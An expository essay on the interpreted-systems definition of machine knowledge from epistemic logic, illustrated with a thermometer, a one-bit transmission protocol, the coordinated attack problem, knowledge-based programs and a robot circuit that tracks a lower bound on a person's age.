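# When a machine's state counts as knowledge: the interpreted-systems definition and trained neural networks

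## What it means for a machine to know something by its state

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Philosophers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s with people in mind. In the 1980s computer scientists applied it to distributed systems, in which several programs or machines, called processes, work together by sending messages and no process can observe another's internal state. Engineers of these systems often describe what a process knows. In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern gives the typical remark that the protocol has to keep running because process 2 does not yet know that process 3 has the value. Computer scientists wanted a definition that would make such remarks precise enough to use in proofs.

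Under the definition most of them settled on, a process knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every state of the whole system that is compatible with the process's own internal state. The definition doesn't refer to minds, beliefs or language, so it applies to any device that can be in more than one state, including a trained neural network. Whether it is useful for a network is a harder question, and the answer depends on details that are much easier to see in a smaller machine.

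### A thermometer with three readings

Suppose a thermometer shows "cold" below 10 degrees, "mild" from 10 up to 20, and "hot" from 20 upwards. It keeps no record and has no clock. When it shows "mild", someone who trusts it can conclude that the room is at 10 degrees or more, but not that it is at exactly 15, because 12 or 19 would have produced the same reading. The thermometer knows by its state that the room is at 10 degrees or more because this is true in every case that fits the reading. The rest of the definition specifies which cases are possible.

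The *local state* of a component is everything inside it at a given moment, which for the thermometer is its reading. The *environment* is whatever else matters, here the temperature of the room and whether a heater is on. A *global state* consists of the local states of all components and the state of the environment. A *run* is one possible history, with a global state for each moment, and a *point* is one moment in one run. The *system* is the set of all runs that the analyst, the person doing the modelling, treats as possible.

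Suppose the analyst allows three runs of three moments each, which makes nine points. Run a is a winter night when the heater is off and the room stays at 5 degrees. Run b is the same night with the heater on. Run c is a spring morning with the heater off.

| Point (run, moment) | Room | Heater | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, 0 | 5° | off | cold |
| a, 1 | 5° | off | cold |
| a, 2 | 5° | off | cold |
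| b, 0 | 5° | on | cold |
| b, 1 | 12° | on | mild |
| b, 2 | 18° | on | mild |
| c, 0 | 15° | off | mild |
| c, 1 | 19° | off | mild |
| c, 2 | 24° | off | hot |

The last ingredient is an *interpretation*, the analyst's rule for which basic propositions are true at which points. "The heater is on" is true at the three points of run b and false elsewhere. A system together with an interpretation is an *interpreted system*, and in it the definition reads as follows. Process i knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point of the system where i has the same local state. Logicians write Kᵢφ for "i knows φ". With rᵢ(m) for the local state of i at moment m of run r:

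Kᵢφ holds at (r, m) exactly when φ holds at every point (r′, m′) of the system such that r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).

To compute K at a point, we use the table to find every point with the same reading. The reading at (b, 1) is "mild", as it is at (b, 2), (c, 0) and (c, 1). The room is at 12, 18, 15 and 19 degrees at these four points, so the thermometer knows that the room is at 10 degrees or more. The heater is on at two of them and off at the other two. So at (b, 1) the thermometer does not know that the heater is on, although it is. Nor does it *know whether* the heater is on, where knowing whether φ means knowing whichever of φ and not-φ is true.

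The "hot" reading gives an odder result. It occurs at only one point, so everything true at that point is true at all points with that reading. The thermometer therefore knows that the room is at exactly 24 degrees, that the heater is off, and that this is moment 2, although it has no clock and no connection to the heater. This knowledge comes from the list of runs, in which no heated room reaches 20 degrees. If the analyst adds a run d, a spring morning with the heater on, in which the room goes from 15 to 22 to 27, then three points share the reading "hot" and the heater is on at two of them. The thermometer no longer knows whether the heater is on, even though the instrument itself hasn't changed. It still knows that the room is at 20 degrees or more, because that holds in any run in which the instrument works as described.

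### Where the definition comes from

The idea that knowing something means having ruled out every possibility in which it is false is older than its use on machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the modern logic of knowledge to a 1951 paper by G. H. von Wright, and credits Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) with giving it possible worlds: a person knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with what the person knows. To apply this definition to computers, a computer scientist needs to know what a world is and what makes it "compatible". Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, reports that critics often complained that nobody could match the worlds of a logical model to the states of a real computer. Interpreted systems address this by taking the worlds to be the points of the system, where a process cannot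 tell two points apart if its local state is the same in both.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out this definition for processors that exchange messages. They first presented a version at a conference in 1984, and they credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting particular definitions of this kind. Halpern lists Parikh and Ramanujam (1985), in *Distributed processes and the logic of knowledge*, and Chandy and Misra (1986), in *How processes learn*, among those who used the same model, though Chandy and Misra compare a process's whole sequence of events where others compare its state. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, came to the definition through robotics. Economists already had something very similar in Robert Aumann's 1976 work, which groups together the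 states of the world that a player cannot tell apart. The standard account is now the textbook by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

### Why this knowledge obeys the S5 axioms

S5 is the traditional name for a set of laws that a notion of knowledge may satisfy. K satisfies all of them because "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation.

That relation between points is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every point has the same local state as itself), symmetric (if x has the same local state as y, then y has the same local state as x) and transitive (if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z). It therefore divides the points into cells that don't overlap. The thermometer, with runs a to c, has a "cold" cell of four points, a "mild" cell of four and a "hot" cell of one. A process knows φ at a point when φ is true at every point in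 the same cell.

*What a process knows is true* (Kφ → φ). If φ is true throughout a point's cell, it is true at the point, because by reflexivity the point lies in its own cell. Philosophers have usually distinguished knowledge from belief by this law.

*Knowledge is closed under known implication* (if Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ). Both φ and φ → ψ are true at every point of the cell, so ψ is too. This holds for any rule about which points count as possible, not only an equivalence relation. Fagin and colleagues remark in the textbook that the possible-worlds approach itself makes this property unavoidable.

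*A process that knows something knows that it knows it* (Kφ → KKφ). Suppose Kφ holds at x. Take any point y with the same local state as x, and any point z with the same local state as y. By transitivity, z has the same local state as x, so φ is true at z. Since z was arbitrary, Kφ holds at y. Since y was arbitrary, KKφ holds at x.

*If a process does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ* (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ). If Kφ fails at a point x, then φ is false at some point u with the same local state as x. By symmetry and transitivity, any point y with the same local state as x also has the same local state as u, so Kφ fails at y too. Since Kφ fails at every such y, the process knows at x that it does not know φ.

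S5 also contains the rule that if φ is true at every point of the system, every process knows φ at every point. The room is not freezing at any of the nine points above, so the thermometer always knows that it is not freezing. The thermometer also knows every theorem of arithmetic, since a theorem is true at all points. Halpern and Moses give the extreme case of a processor that is always in the same state. It cannot distinguish any point from another, yet it knows every fact that holds throughout the system. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and it becomes a serious problem when computation is hard.

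The last axiom looks wrong as a description of people. Someone who wrongly believes that the shop is open does not know that it is open, and she does not know that she does not know it. Halpern grants that the philosophers' criticisms of S5 are legitimate, but defends K because it matches one real use of the word "know" and helps in analysing algorithms. The axiom needs little defence for the thermometer. "It knows that it does not know whether the heater is on" means that, whichever "mild" point is the actual one, there is a "mild" point with the heater on and another with the heater off. The thermometer does not introspect, so the axiom's name is rather misleading.

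### Knowledge that someone outside ascribes

In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi described this notion of knowledge as external. They wrote that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of it, and that the designer uses it to reason about the system. They added that it applies equally well to sensors taking readings, robots and people. The textbook by Fagin and colleagues applies it even to wires and message buffers, and explains that it uses the word "ascribe" because an agent need not compute what it knows. Sergot calls it a bird's-eye notion. Kᵢφ means that the local state of i contains enough information to establish φ, whether or not i has worked φ out.

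This is easy to forget because "knows" ordinarily implies more. In people, knowing that the room is warm usually goes with being able to say so, act on it and notice if it stops being true. K guarantees none of these. If a thermometer knows whether the room is below 10 degrees, then no reading occurs both at points below 10 degrees and at points above. It doesn't follow that the thermometer has some part that one could ask. Finding a way to ask a trained model is a separate research problem, which its proponents named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

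A designer would want such a thin notion largely because a process can act only on what is in its local state. Suppose a general must attack only if the other general attacks too. If the first general's state is compatible with the other not attacking, no program can make the attack safe. Halpern and Moses use K to prove impossibilities of this sort. K suits these proofs because it counts everything that follows from a process's state as knowledge, so a process that cannot do something with that knowledge cannot do it at all.

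In the older AI approach, as Rosenschein describes it, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of some formal language, or encodes other sentences from which that sentence can be derived by the rules of a logic. Halpern and Moses mention a stricter form, which they think suits some applications, in which a processor knows φ only if φ itself is stored in a designated part of its storage. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by how the machine's states correlate with the states of its environment over time. The analyst uses a logic to describe what the machine knows, but the machine itself need not contain one.

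Each approach can count something as knowledge that the other does not. The thermometer stores no sentences, yet by K it knows that the room is below 10 degrees whenever it shows "cold". Suppose a control box has the line "the heater is on" in its database, written there at the factory and never updated. In run b the sentence is true, and someone who ascribes knowledge by looking at stored sentences may well say that the box knows it. But K depends on whether the machine's state varies with the facts, and it does not hold here because the box is in the same state in run a, where the heater is off.

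### Knowing whether, at every point

One consequence of the definition matters a great deal for classifiers and language models, and its proof is only a few lines long.

A process knows whether φ at every point of a system exactly when φ is a function of the process's local state. This means that some rule f assigns *true* or *false* to each local state, and at every point φ has the truth value that f assigns to the local state there.

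First, suppose the process knows whether φ at every point. Take two points x and y at which it has the same local state. At x it knows φ or it knows not-φ. If it knows φ, then φ is true at every point with that local state, so at both x and y. If it knows not-φ, then φ is false at both. Either way φ has the same truth value at x and at y. So each local state that occurs in the system has just one truth value that goes with it, and f can assign that value. (What f assigns to states that never occur makes no difference.)

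For the other direction, suppose there is such an f, and let s be the process's local state at an arbitrary point x. If f(s) is *true*, then φ is true at every point where the local state is s, so the process knows φ at x. If f(s) is *false*, then φ is false at all of those points, so the process knows not-φ at x.

Chandy and Misra express the same idea in different terms. A process is "sure" of a predicate if it knows the predicate's value, and a predicate is "local" to a process that is always sure of it. A local predicate has the same value in any two computations that look the same to the process. They define knowledge over sequences of events, but note that most of their results also hold if one compares states instead. They also show that "process p knows b" is local to p for any predicate b, which combines the two introspection axioms.

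The room counts as comfortable here if it is between 12 and 20 degrees. In runs a to c, the room is comfortable at all four "mild" points and at none of the others. The rule that sends "mild" to *true* and the other two readings to *false* is therefore always right, so the thermometer knows at every point whether the room is comfortable. No such rule exists for the heater. Across the nine points, there are 512 possible patterns of true and false for φ. The thermometer's three readings allow only eight rules, so it always knows whether φ for only eight of those patterns, including "always true" and "always false".

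The claim requires only that f exist in the mathematical sense, as a table would. The function may be extremely complicated, and neither the process nor anyone else needs a practical way to compute it.

### The three choices

Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct answer to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and Katz and Taubenfeld (1986), in *What processes know*, likewise found a variety of reasonable definitions. Even an analyst who has settled on K still has to choose the possible runs, what counts as the local state, and the interpretation. The machine does not determine any of these choices, and each can change what it knows.

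What a machine knows depends on which runs the system includes. Adding run d removed the thermometer's knowledge about the heater. Adding a run in which the thermometer has jammed at "mild" in a room at 5 degrees would remove more. A "mild" reading would then no longer give knowledge even that the room is at 10 degrees or more, including at all the points where the thermometer works perfectly. The textbook gives a similar example about a person, in which a man walking in the San Francisco sun knows that it is sunny there as long as the model contains no world in which he is hallucinating and it is raining. Fischer and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, found that different restrictions on the global states produce notions of knowledge with fundamentally different properties.

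The 1986 paper by Fagin and colleagues describes a situation that the S5 axioms permit but that cannot occur. Two robots, Alice and Bob, observe the weather, exchange honest messages and never forget anything. Alice does not know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry. If it were dry, neither robot would know it. Bob could then truthfully send "I do not know that it is raining", and Alice would work out that it is dry. But two robots cannot learn the weather by talking if neither had any information about it to start with, so it must be raining. The same argument applies in every state where Alice has the same information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

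Suppose the fact in question is "the line between us is up" instead of "it is raining", and Alice sends a hello that arrives. Bob then knows that the line is up. Alice does not know whether it is, but she does know that either it is up and Bob knows it, or it is down and Bob cannot tell. The argument excluded this situation by relying on a message from Bob that would never have arrived with the line down. S5 holds in both systems, and which further laws hold depends on what can happen in each system's runs.

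Choosing a local state means deciding what counts as part of the process and how much of its past to include. Suppose the thermometer has a paper strip that records its readings, and the strip is part of the local state. At point (b, 1) the strip reads "cold, mild". Only run b produces that sequence, so the thermometer now knows that the heater is on. Halpern and Moses call the extreme version the complete-history interpretation. Under it, a process's view is everything it has observed, so it never forgets, and it knows at least as many basic facts as under any other choice of view. If the view is just the current state, a process can forget, since two different pasts may lead to the same state. Halpern and Moses also mention the contents of memory, and even the position of the program counter, as possible views. The complete history is the right choice for proving that something cannot be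 done, but the wrong one for determining what information a device with no strip has available. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi point out that an agent that never forgets will in general need unbounded memory, which no physical machine has.

The interpretation seems the least problematic of the three, and for a thermometer it mostly is, because everybody agrees on what "below 10 degrees" means. The meaning of "comfortable" is less clear. When the comfortable range was 12 to 20 degrees, the thermometer always knew whether the room was comfortable. If the range starts at 15 instead, the room is uncomfortable at point (b, 1), where it is at 12 degrees, and comfortable at the other three "mild" points, so at a "mild" reading the thermometer does not know whether the room is comfortable. The runs and the readings are the same in both cases. The analyst also decides which propositions there are. In standard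 epistemic logic, the set of propositions is complete from the outset and no process can add to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Until somebody specifies the points at which "comfortable" is true, the question of whether the thermometer knows the room is comfortable has no answer.

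## Two processes on an unreliable channel

For the thermometer, the analyst had to decide which nights were possible and what "comfortable" meant. With a communication protocol, the analyst has much less to decide, because a programmer has already specified what each process stores and does next. Computer scientists developed the definition with such protocols in mind, and their standard small example is sending a single bit.

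### Sending one bit

In the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, a sender S has to send one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages in either direction. Time is divided into rounds, and each message either arrives in the round it is sent or is lost. The line never alters a message or delivers one that nobody sent. S sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement from R. R sends nothing until it receives the bit, and then sends an acknowledgement in every later round.

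S's local state is its bit, plus a mark "ack" once an acknowledgement has arrived. R's local state is empty until the bit arrives, and then it is the value received. Neither process has a clock or counts messages. The system contains every run that these rules and the line allow. In the run below, the bit is 0 and the line loses only S's first message.

| Time | In the round just ended | S's state | R's state |
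|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | empty |
| 1 | S sends the bit, the line loses it | 0 | empty |
| 2 | S sends the bit, it arrives | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | S sends the bit, R sends an acknowledgement, both arrive | 0, ack | 0 |
| 4 | S is silent, R sends an acknowledgement | 0, ack | 0 |

At times 0 and 1, S knows that the bit is 0, since its state contains the bit. R does not know this, because R's state is also empty at points where the bit is 1. S does not know at time 0 that R lacks the bit, although nobody has sent anything yet. S has no clock, so it is in the same state at time 2, when R has the bit. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) analyses a version in which S's state includes the time. In that version, S knows at time 0 that R does not have the bit.

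At time 2, R's state is 0. R stores only what S sent, so R is in this state only at points where S's bit is 0. R therefore knows the bit. S's state has not changed, so S still does not know whether R knows the bit.

At time 3 the acknowledgement puts S into the state "0, ack". S can reach that state only if R sent an acknowledgement, and R sends one only after it has the bit. So R knows the bit at every point where S is in this state, which means S knows that R knows the bit. R's state is the same as at time 2, and R never learns whether S has received an acknowledgement.

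Suppose the programmer changes the protocol so that S stops permanently in a state where it does not know that R knows the bit. By the definition of K, the system then contains a point where S is in that state and R does not know the bit. S's actions depend only on its state, so S stops there too, and R never learns the bit. R may already have the bit in the actual run, but the protocol fails in another possible run. S can safely stop once it knows that R knows the bit, because R's state never changes after it has the bit. This is a case of the knowledge of preconditions principle, by which a process that may act only under some condition must know that the condition holds when it acts.

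R has to keep sending acknowledgements forever. S could acknowledge the acknowledgement, and R could stop when that message arrived, but then S would have to repeat it indefinitely, since S could not know that R had received it. The textbook notes that this only moves the problem up one level. When the task is to deliver a bit, the remaining uncertainty leads to some wasted messages, but it is much more serious if the two processes must act at the same moment.

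### Two generals who must attack together

Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first distributed problem proved unsolvable. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If they attack together they win, and if one attacks alone it loses. The generals have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. In Halpern and Moses's version, the messenger happens to get through every time that night, and the generals still cannot attack.

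Suppose that A's proposal reaches B, B's acknowledgement reaches A, and both attack at dawn. B cannot tell this run from one in which his acknowledgement was lost, so he attacks in that run too. If the protocol never lets a general attack alone, A also attacks there. But A cannot tell that run from one in which the proposal itself was lost, since in both he has sent a proposal and heard nothing. So if the generals attack after both messages arrive, A also attacks when no message arrives and B has never heard of a plan. Adding more acknowledgements adds steps to the argument but does not change the conclusion.

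To state the general result, Halpern and Moses need a notion of what a group knows. Everyone knows φ, written Eφ, if each member of the group knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. φ is *common knowledge*, written Cφ, if all of these hold at once:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

In their textbook, Fagin and colleagues credit the philosopher David Lewis with the first study of common knowledge, in his work on conventions. A driver who knows that red means stop is still not safe, because she may not know whether other drivers know it too.

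A step leads from one point to another if at least one member of the group has the same local state at both. Eφ holds at a point if φ is true at every point one step away, E²φ if φ is true at every point two steps away, and Cφ if φ is true at every point reachable in a finite number of steps. φ is therefore not common knowledge if even one chain of steps, however long, ends at a point where φ is false.

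Halpern and Moses take a general's local state to be his complete history, including his clock readings if he has a clock. They assume that his protocol is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action. They then show that whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose both attack at some point. At any other point where A has the same history, A also attacks, and so does B because the protocol is correct. The same holds at points where B has the same history. Both generals are therefore attacking at every point one step away. Repeating the argument extends this to points two steps away, and so on for any number of steps.

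The rest of the proof shows that messages cannot produce this common knowledge. Delivery is not guaranteed in a system if it is always possible that no message arrives from now on, and if a process that has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either. In a run where the last message to arrive reached B, A has received nothing since, so there is another run in which A has the same history and that message never arrived. One step for A leads there. Further steps remove the other deliveries one by one, until the chain reaches a point where no message has arrived. The generals don't attack there, because they began without a plan. "Both are attacking" is therefore never common knowledge, and the only correct protocols are those in which neither general ever attacks.

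A finite number of levels of "everyone knows" is enough for some problems, such as a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss. Several children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If two children are muddy, both already knew the announced fact, but neither knew that the other knew it. The announcement supplies that second level, and both answer "yes" the second time he asks. With k muddy children, k levels are enough and k − 1 are not. The generals can also reach any finite level if enough messages arrive, but no finite level is enough for them.

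The theorem allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If the generals share a perfect clock, it is common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. A real general might also accept less than a simultaneous attack. No protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow, but Halpern and Moses think it is straightforward to make the second attack highly likely, given suitable delivery probabilities.

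Even guaranteed delivery may not produce common knowledge. In their example, two processors, R2 and D2, both know that a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds to arrive. The message does not include the time it was sent. R2 has to wait ε seconds before it knows that D2 has the message. D2 cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to allow for the possibility that R2 is still waiting. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the sending never becomes common knowledge. If every message took exactly ε seconds, the sending would be common knowledge ε seconds after it happened. The actual run could be the same in both cases, with the message sent at noon and received ε seconds later. The cases differ only in which other runs are possible.

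Halpern and Moses point out that real systems always have some imprecision in timing, so strictly speaking their processes never gain common knowledge of anything new. Yet real databases do reach agreement. Their explanation is that most coordination need not be perfectly simultaneous, and that an engineer can often safely reason with a simplified model in which common knowledge is attainable.

### Programs that test for knowledge

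If the sender may stop exactly when it knows that the receiver knows the bit, a designer can write that condition into the program. A *knowledge-based program*, which Halpern and Fagin introduced in 1989, contains instructions such as "if you know that R knows the bit, do nothing; otherwise send the bit". An ordinary program would test whether the acknowledgement variable is set, whereas the knowledge test doesn't specify how the sender finds out. For instance, *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009) points out that when S has a sequence of bits to send, a request from R for the next bit can serve as an acknowledgement, because S can infer from it that R has all the earlier ones.

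Such a program therefore behaves differently on different channels, even though its text stays the same. If messages always arrive in the round they are sent, S knows after one round that R has the bit, without an acknowledgement. In their 2018 paper, Halpern and Moses consider a channel on which every message arrives after exactly five rounds. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, while one that stops once it knows that R has the bit sends it five times.

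Sending the bit once would be enough. No sender can follow the obvious improvement, which is to let S stop as soon as it knows that R *will eventually* receive the bit. If S sends the bit, S knows that it will arrive, so S should not have sent it. If S never sends the bit, it will never arrive, so S should send it. Halpern and Moses report that this program was in a draft of the textbook for several months before they and their co-authors saw the problem.

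In a knowledge-based program, what the processes do depends on K, K depends on the set of runs, and the runs depend on what the processes do. An ordinary protocol implements the program if, when the knowledge tests are evaluated over all the protocol's runs, the program prescribes exactly that protocol. A program may have no such protocol, one, or several.

*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) discusses a program with two solutions. A variable x starts at 0, and the only process cannot see it. The program is "if you know that x is not 1, set x to 3; if you know that x is not 3, set x to 1". Suppose that x only ever takes the values 0 and 1. Then the process knows that x is not 3 but does not know that x is not 1, so it sets x to 1, which agrees with the supposition. If x only ever takes the values 0 and 3, the process knows that x is not 1 but does not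 know that x is not 3, so it sets x to 3, which is equally consistent. The program's text does not determine which of these two facts the process knows. The knowledge-based program for bit transmission has only one solution, so it avoids this problem.

To repair the impossible sender, Halpern and Moses suggest having S stop when R would eventually get the bit *even if S sent nothing more*. To evaluate that condition, the analyst has to add runs in which S departs from its protocol. In the enlarged system S no longer knows how it will behave, so they rank the runs by likelihood and replace knowledge in the test with a kind of belief. With this change, the sender on the five-round line sends one message.

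### A state of knowledge that some systems allow

The 1986 paper by Fagin and colleagues makes the dependence on runs precise. In its example, Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that Bob knows the answer if p is true and does not know it if p is false. She had this kind of knowledge about the line to Bob after her hello, but could not have it about the weather.

Alice can get into this state even when a failed line does not silence Bob. To show this, the paper gives Bob a separate return link that never fails, and lets p be "the link from Alice to Bob is up". Alice sends her hello, it arrives, and she is again in this state. If the hello never came, Bob could reply "I don't know that the link is up", and Alice would then learn that the link is down. Whether a message arrives is evidence about p, so talk alone can tell Alice and Bob something new about the link, whereas it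 could not tell the robots anything new about the weather.

Forgetting makes the state attainable even if p is about the weather. Suppose Alice knows that Bob may forget that it is dry but never forgets that it is raining. It is raining and Bob knows it. He sends her "I know whether it is raining", and then "I don't know that it is dry". Alice can't tell whether it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob knew this when he sent his first message but has since forgotten.

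Fagin and colleagues identify three assumptions that together exclude the state. The first is that processes never forget. The second is that each process's initial observation depends only on the environment, and the processes' observations do not constrain one another. The third is that, given the processes' initial states, the environment does not affect what can happen afterwards. Both examples with the link violate the third assumption, since the state of the link determines whether the hello arrives. The example with the forgetful Bob violates the first.

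S5 remains *sound* in all of these systems, which means that everything provable from its axioms is true in them. What changes is whether S5 is *complete*, that is, whether every general law of knowledge in such systems is provable from the axioms. Under all three assumptions together it is not. To state the missing law, let Iφ mean that someone who had every process's local state at once would know φ, and let e be a complete description of the environment. The law is

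I¬e → K₁¬e ∨ … ∨ Kₙ¬e.

If the processes could rule out e by pooling their information, then at least one of them can rule it out alone. At the start of a run, this holds because their observations don't constrain one another. If no process can rule out e alone, then e could have produced each process's observation, and therefore all of them together.

The law excludes Alice's state. Alice does not know that it is raining, so she has the same local state at some dry point. At that point, neither robot knows that it is dry. By the law, their combined states don't rule out rain either, so there is a rainy point where both robots have the same local states as at the dry one. Alice knows the same things at the rainy point, so Bob must know there that it is raining. But Bob has the same local state at the dry point, so he would also know there that it is raining, which is impossible because it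 is dry.

The law fails when the line is unreliable. Suppose the line is down and Alice has sent her hello. Alice does not know that the line is down, because her hello may have arrived. Bob does not know either, because Alice may not have sent one. Anyone who could see both that Alice sent a hello and that Bob received nothing would know that the line is down. The 1986 paper proves that dropping any one of the three assumptions makes every state of knowledge that S5 permits attainable in some system, and S5 is complete again. An analyst who reasons about a protocol from S5 alone will never derive anything false, but may consider a state possible when the protocol can never produce it.

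### What the programmer has already settled

These results are exact because a person wrote the protocol. It specifies what a process does in each local state, so the analyst can calculate the set of runs after fixing the initial states and the behaviour of the line. The local states consist of variables the programmer declared. The interpretation is just as easy to supply, since "the bit is 0" is true when S's variable is 0. The analyst can learn what S's "ack" mark stands for by reading the instruction that sets it.

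The analyst still has some choices to make. The textbook remarks on how many there are even for one bit and two processes, and calls representing a system more of an art than a science. Whether S has a clock affects what it knows at time 0. The assumption about the line matters more, and it can turn out to be false. If the analyst adds runs in which the line turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, R's state no longer guarantees anything about S's bit, so R never knows the bit, even in runs where the line works perfectly, and S never knows that R knows it. A sender that follows the knowledge-based program would then keep sending forever, while one that waits for an acknowledgement would stop as before, sometimes after R had stored the wrong value. An engineer can test this assumption separately by sending known bits down the line and comparing them with what comes out, because the specification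 already determines which bit is the right one.

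## A robot that stores no sentences

The designer of a message protocol can calculate its possible runs because she writes the rules for both ends of the line. A robot's designer writes only the robot's rules, and what the robot's states reveal about a building depends on how the building and the people in it behave. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) showed that a designer can still prove what such a machine knows, even if it stores no formulas. The paper belongs to the situated-automata approach, which Rosenschein had contrasted a year earlier with the use of stored sentences.

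*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes the usual robot design of the time, in which the robot stores a database of logical formulas and derives new ones as sensor readings come in. A robot that has to react many times a second often doesn't have time to make these derivations or to keep the database consistent with a changing world. Rosenschein and Kaelbling therefore have the designer, with the help of a compiler, do all the reasoning before the robot runs, and the robot receives only the resulting circuit.

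### What a register can know

A register is a storage cell in a circuit. At each clock tick, the circuit computes the register's next value from its present value and the sensor inputs. Rosenschein and Kaelbling treat every register and wire as something that can have knowledge, with its current value as its local state. When they say that a register carries a piece of information, they mean that the register knows it in the sense of K.

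No value has to look like a sentence for this to work. It only has to occur when the fact holds and at no other time, and the same number may carry different information in two different registers. Infinitely many sentences follow from what a register knows, but they take up no space because the register doesn't store them. (Logical omniscience does not go away, as Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, points out for fast machines of this type.)

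If one register knows p and another knows q, then the pair knows that both are true. A designer can therefore build the parts separately, and the whole machine can know a conjunction that no single component knows. However, a circuit that maps two values to the same output loses information. If the first value guarantees p and the second guarantees q, the output guarantees only that p or q is true.

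### Fred's age

Rosenschein and Kaelbling illustrate the method with a register that holds a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. It contains a *valid bit* and a whole number. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14. If the valid bit is 0, the number means nothing. Their rule for combining two such values keeps the larger number if both are valid, and the valid one if only one is.

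Rosenschein and Kaelbling don't say where the values come from, so in this example the robot guards the door of a club and has a card reader. The club issues blue cards only to people aged 14 or over and red cards only to people aged 19 or over. The reader outputs [1, 14] for a blue card, [1, 19] for a red one and [0, 0] when there is no card. At each tick the circuit combines the reader's output with the register's value and stores the result for the next tick. A second small circuit outputs 1 if the valid bit is 1 and the number is at least 18, and 0 otherwise. Rosenschein and Kaelbling obtain this second circuit from the background fact that 18-year-olds can vote.

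| Tick | Card shown | Reader | Register | Voting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blue | [1, 14] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| 1 | none | [0, 0] | [1, 14] | 0 |
| 2 | red | [1, 19] | [1, 14] | 0 |
| 3 | blue | [1, 14] | [1, 19] | 1 |
| 4 | none | [0, 0] | [1, 19] | 1 |

To trust the register, the designer makes two assumptions about the world. The first is that the reader's output is always true, which means that Fred shows only his own cards and the club follows its rules. The second is that Fred never gets younger.

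The proof that the register can be trusted goes tick by tick. At tick 0 the valid bit is 0, so the register contains no claim that could be false. Now suppose that the register's claim is true at some tick. By the first assumption, the reader's claim is also true at that tick, so Fred is at least as old as the larger of the two numbers. By the second assumption, he still is one tick later, which is what the register's value then means. The register's claim is therefore true at every tick of every run that satisfies the assumptions. In particular, Fred is at least 19 at every point where the register's value is [1, 19], so at those points the register knows that he is.

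Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove this for any machine built to the same recipe. The designer chooses three functions. M takes a value to the condition that the value is supposed to mean. S takes a condition to whatever must be true one tick after it holds. R takes a condition to the value that best represents it. If φ₀ is what the designer knows about the start of every run, then the first value v₀ and the update rule f are

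v₀ = R(φ₀)

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v)))

Here u is the sensor input, M_in gives its meaning, v is the register's old value, and ∩ means that both conditions hold. Read from the inside out, the formula takes what the input and the old value jointly guarantee, works out what this implies for the next tick, and stores the result. R may lose detail but must not add any. It can turn "Fred is at least 19 and left-handed" into [1, 19], but not into [1, 20]. The general proof uses the same induction and also starts by assuming that the inputs are true.

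The robot can know that Fred can vote without having a voting sensor, because every run in the system contains the same voting law. The law was a sentence in the designer's description, and all that remains of it in the circuit is a comparison with the number 18. The voting output knows that Fred can vote whenever it is 1. When it is 0, it doesn't know whether he can, because he may be 50 and carrying a blue card.

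Rosenschein and Kaelbling had a working compiler for this, called RULER. The programmer describes the environment in rules like those of the logic-programming language Prolog and names the conditions to track. RULER proves theorems about what is true at the start and what will be true next, and turns the proofs into a circuit. If the programmer stops RULER early, the circuit is still correct, though it may know less than it could have.

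They ran RULER only on several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. Studying existing computer-vision algorithms in the same terms helped them understand those algorithms better, but they did not learn how to compile a description of a less constrained scene into a circuit that recognises things in it. The method works only to the extent that someone can write down how the environment behaves, which nobody could do for images.

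### When an assumption fails

Suppose Fred is 12 and borrows his sister's red card. The register goes to [1, 19], and the robot treats him as an adult. This is not false knowledge, since K applies only to what is true. If the analyst keeps the system as it was, that evening is not one of its runs, so the definition does not apply to it. If the analyst adds the evening as a run, the system has a point where the register holds [1, 19] and Fred is 12. The register then never knows that Fred is at least 19, even on evenings when he is 40 and shows his own card.

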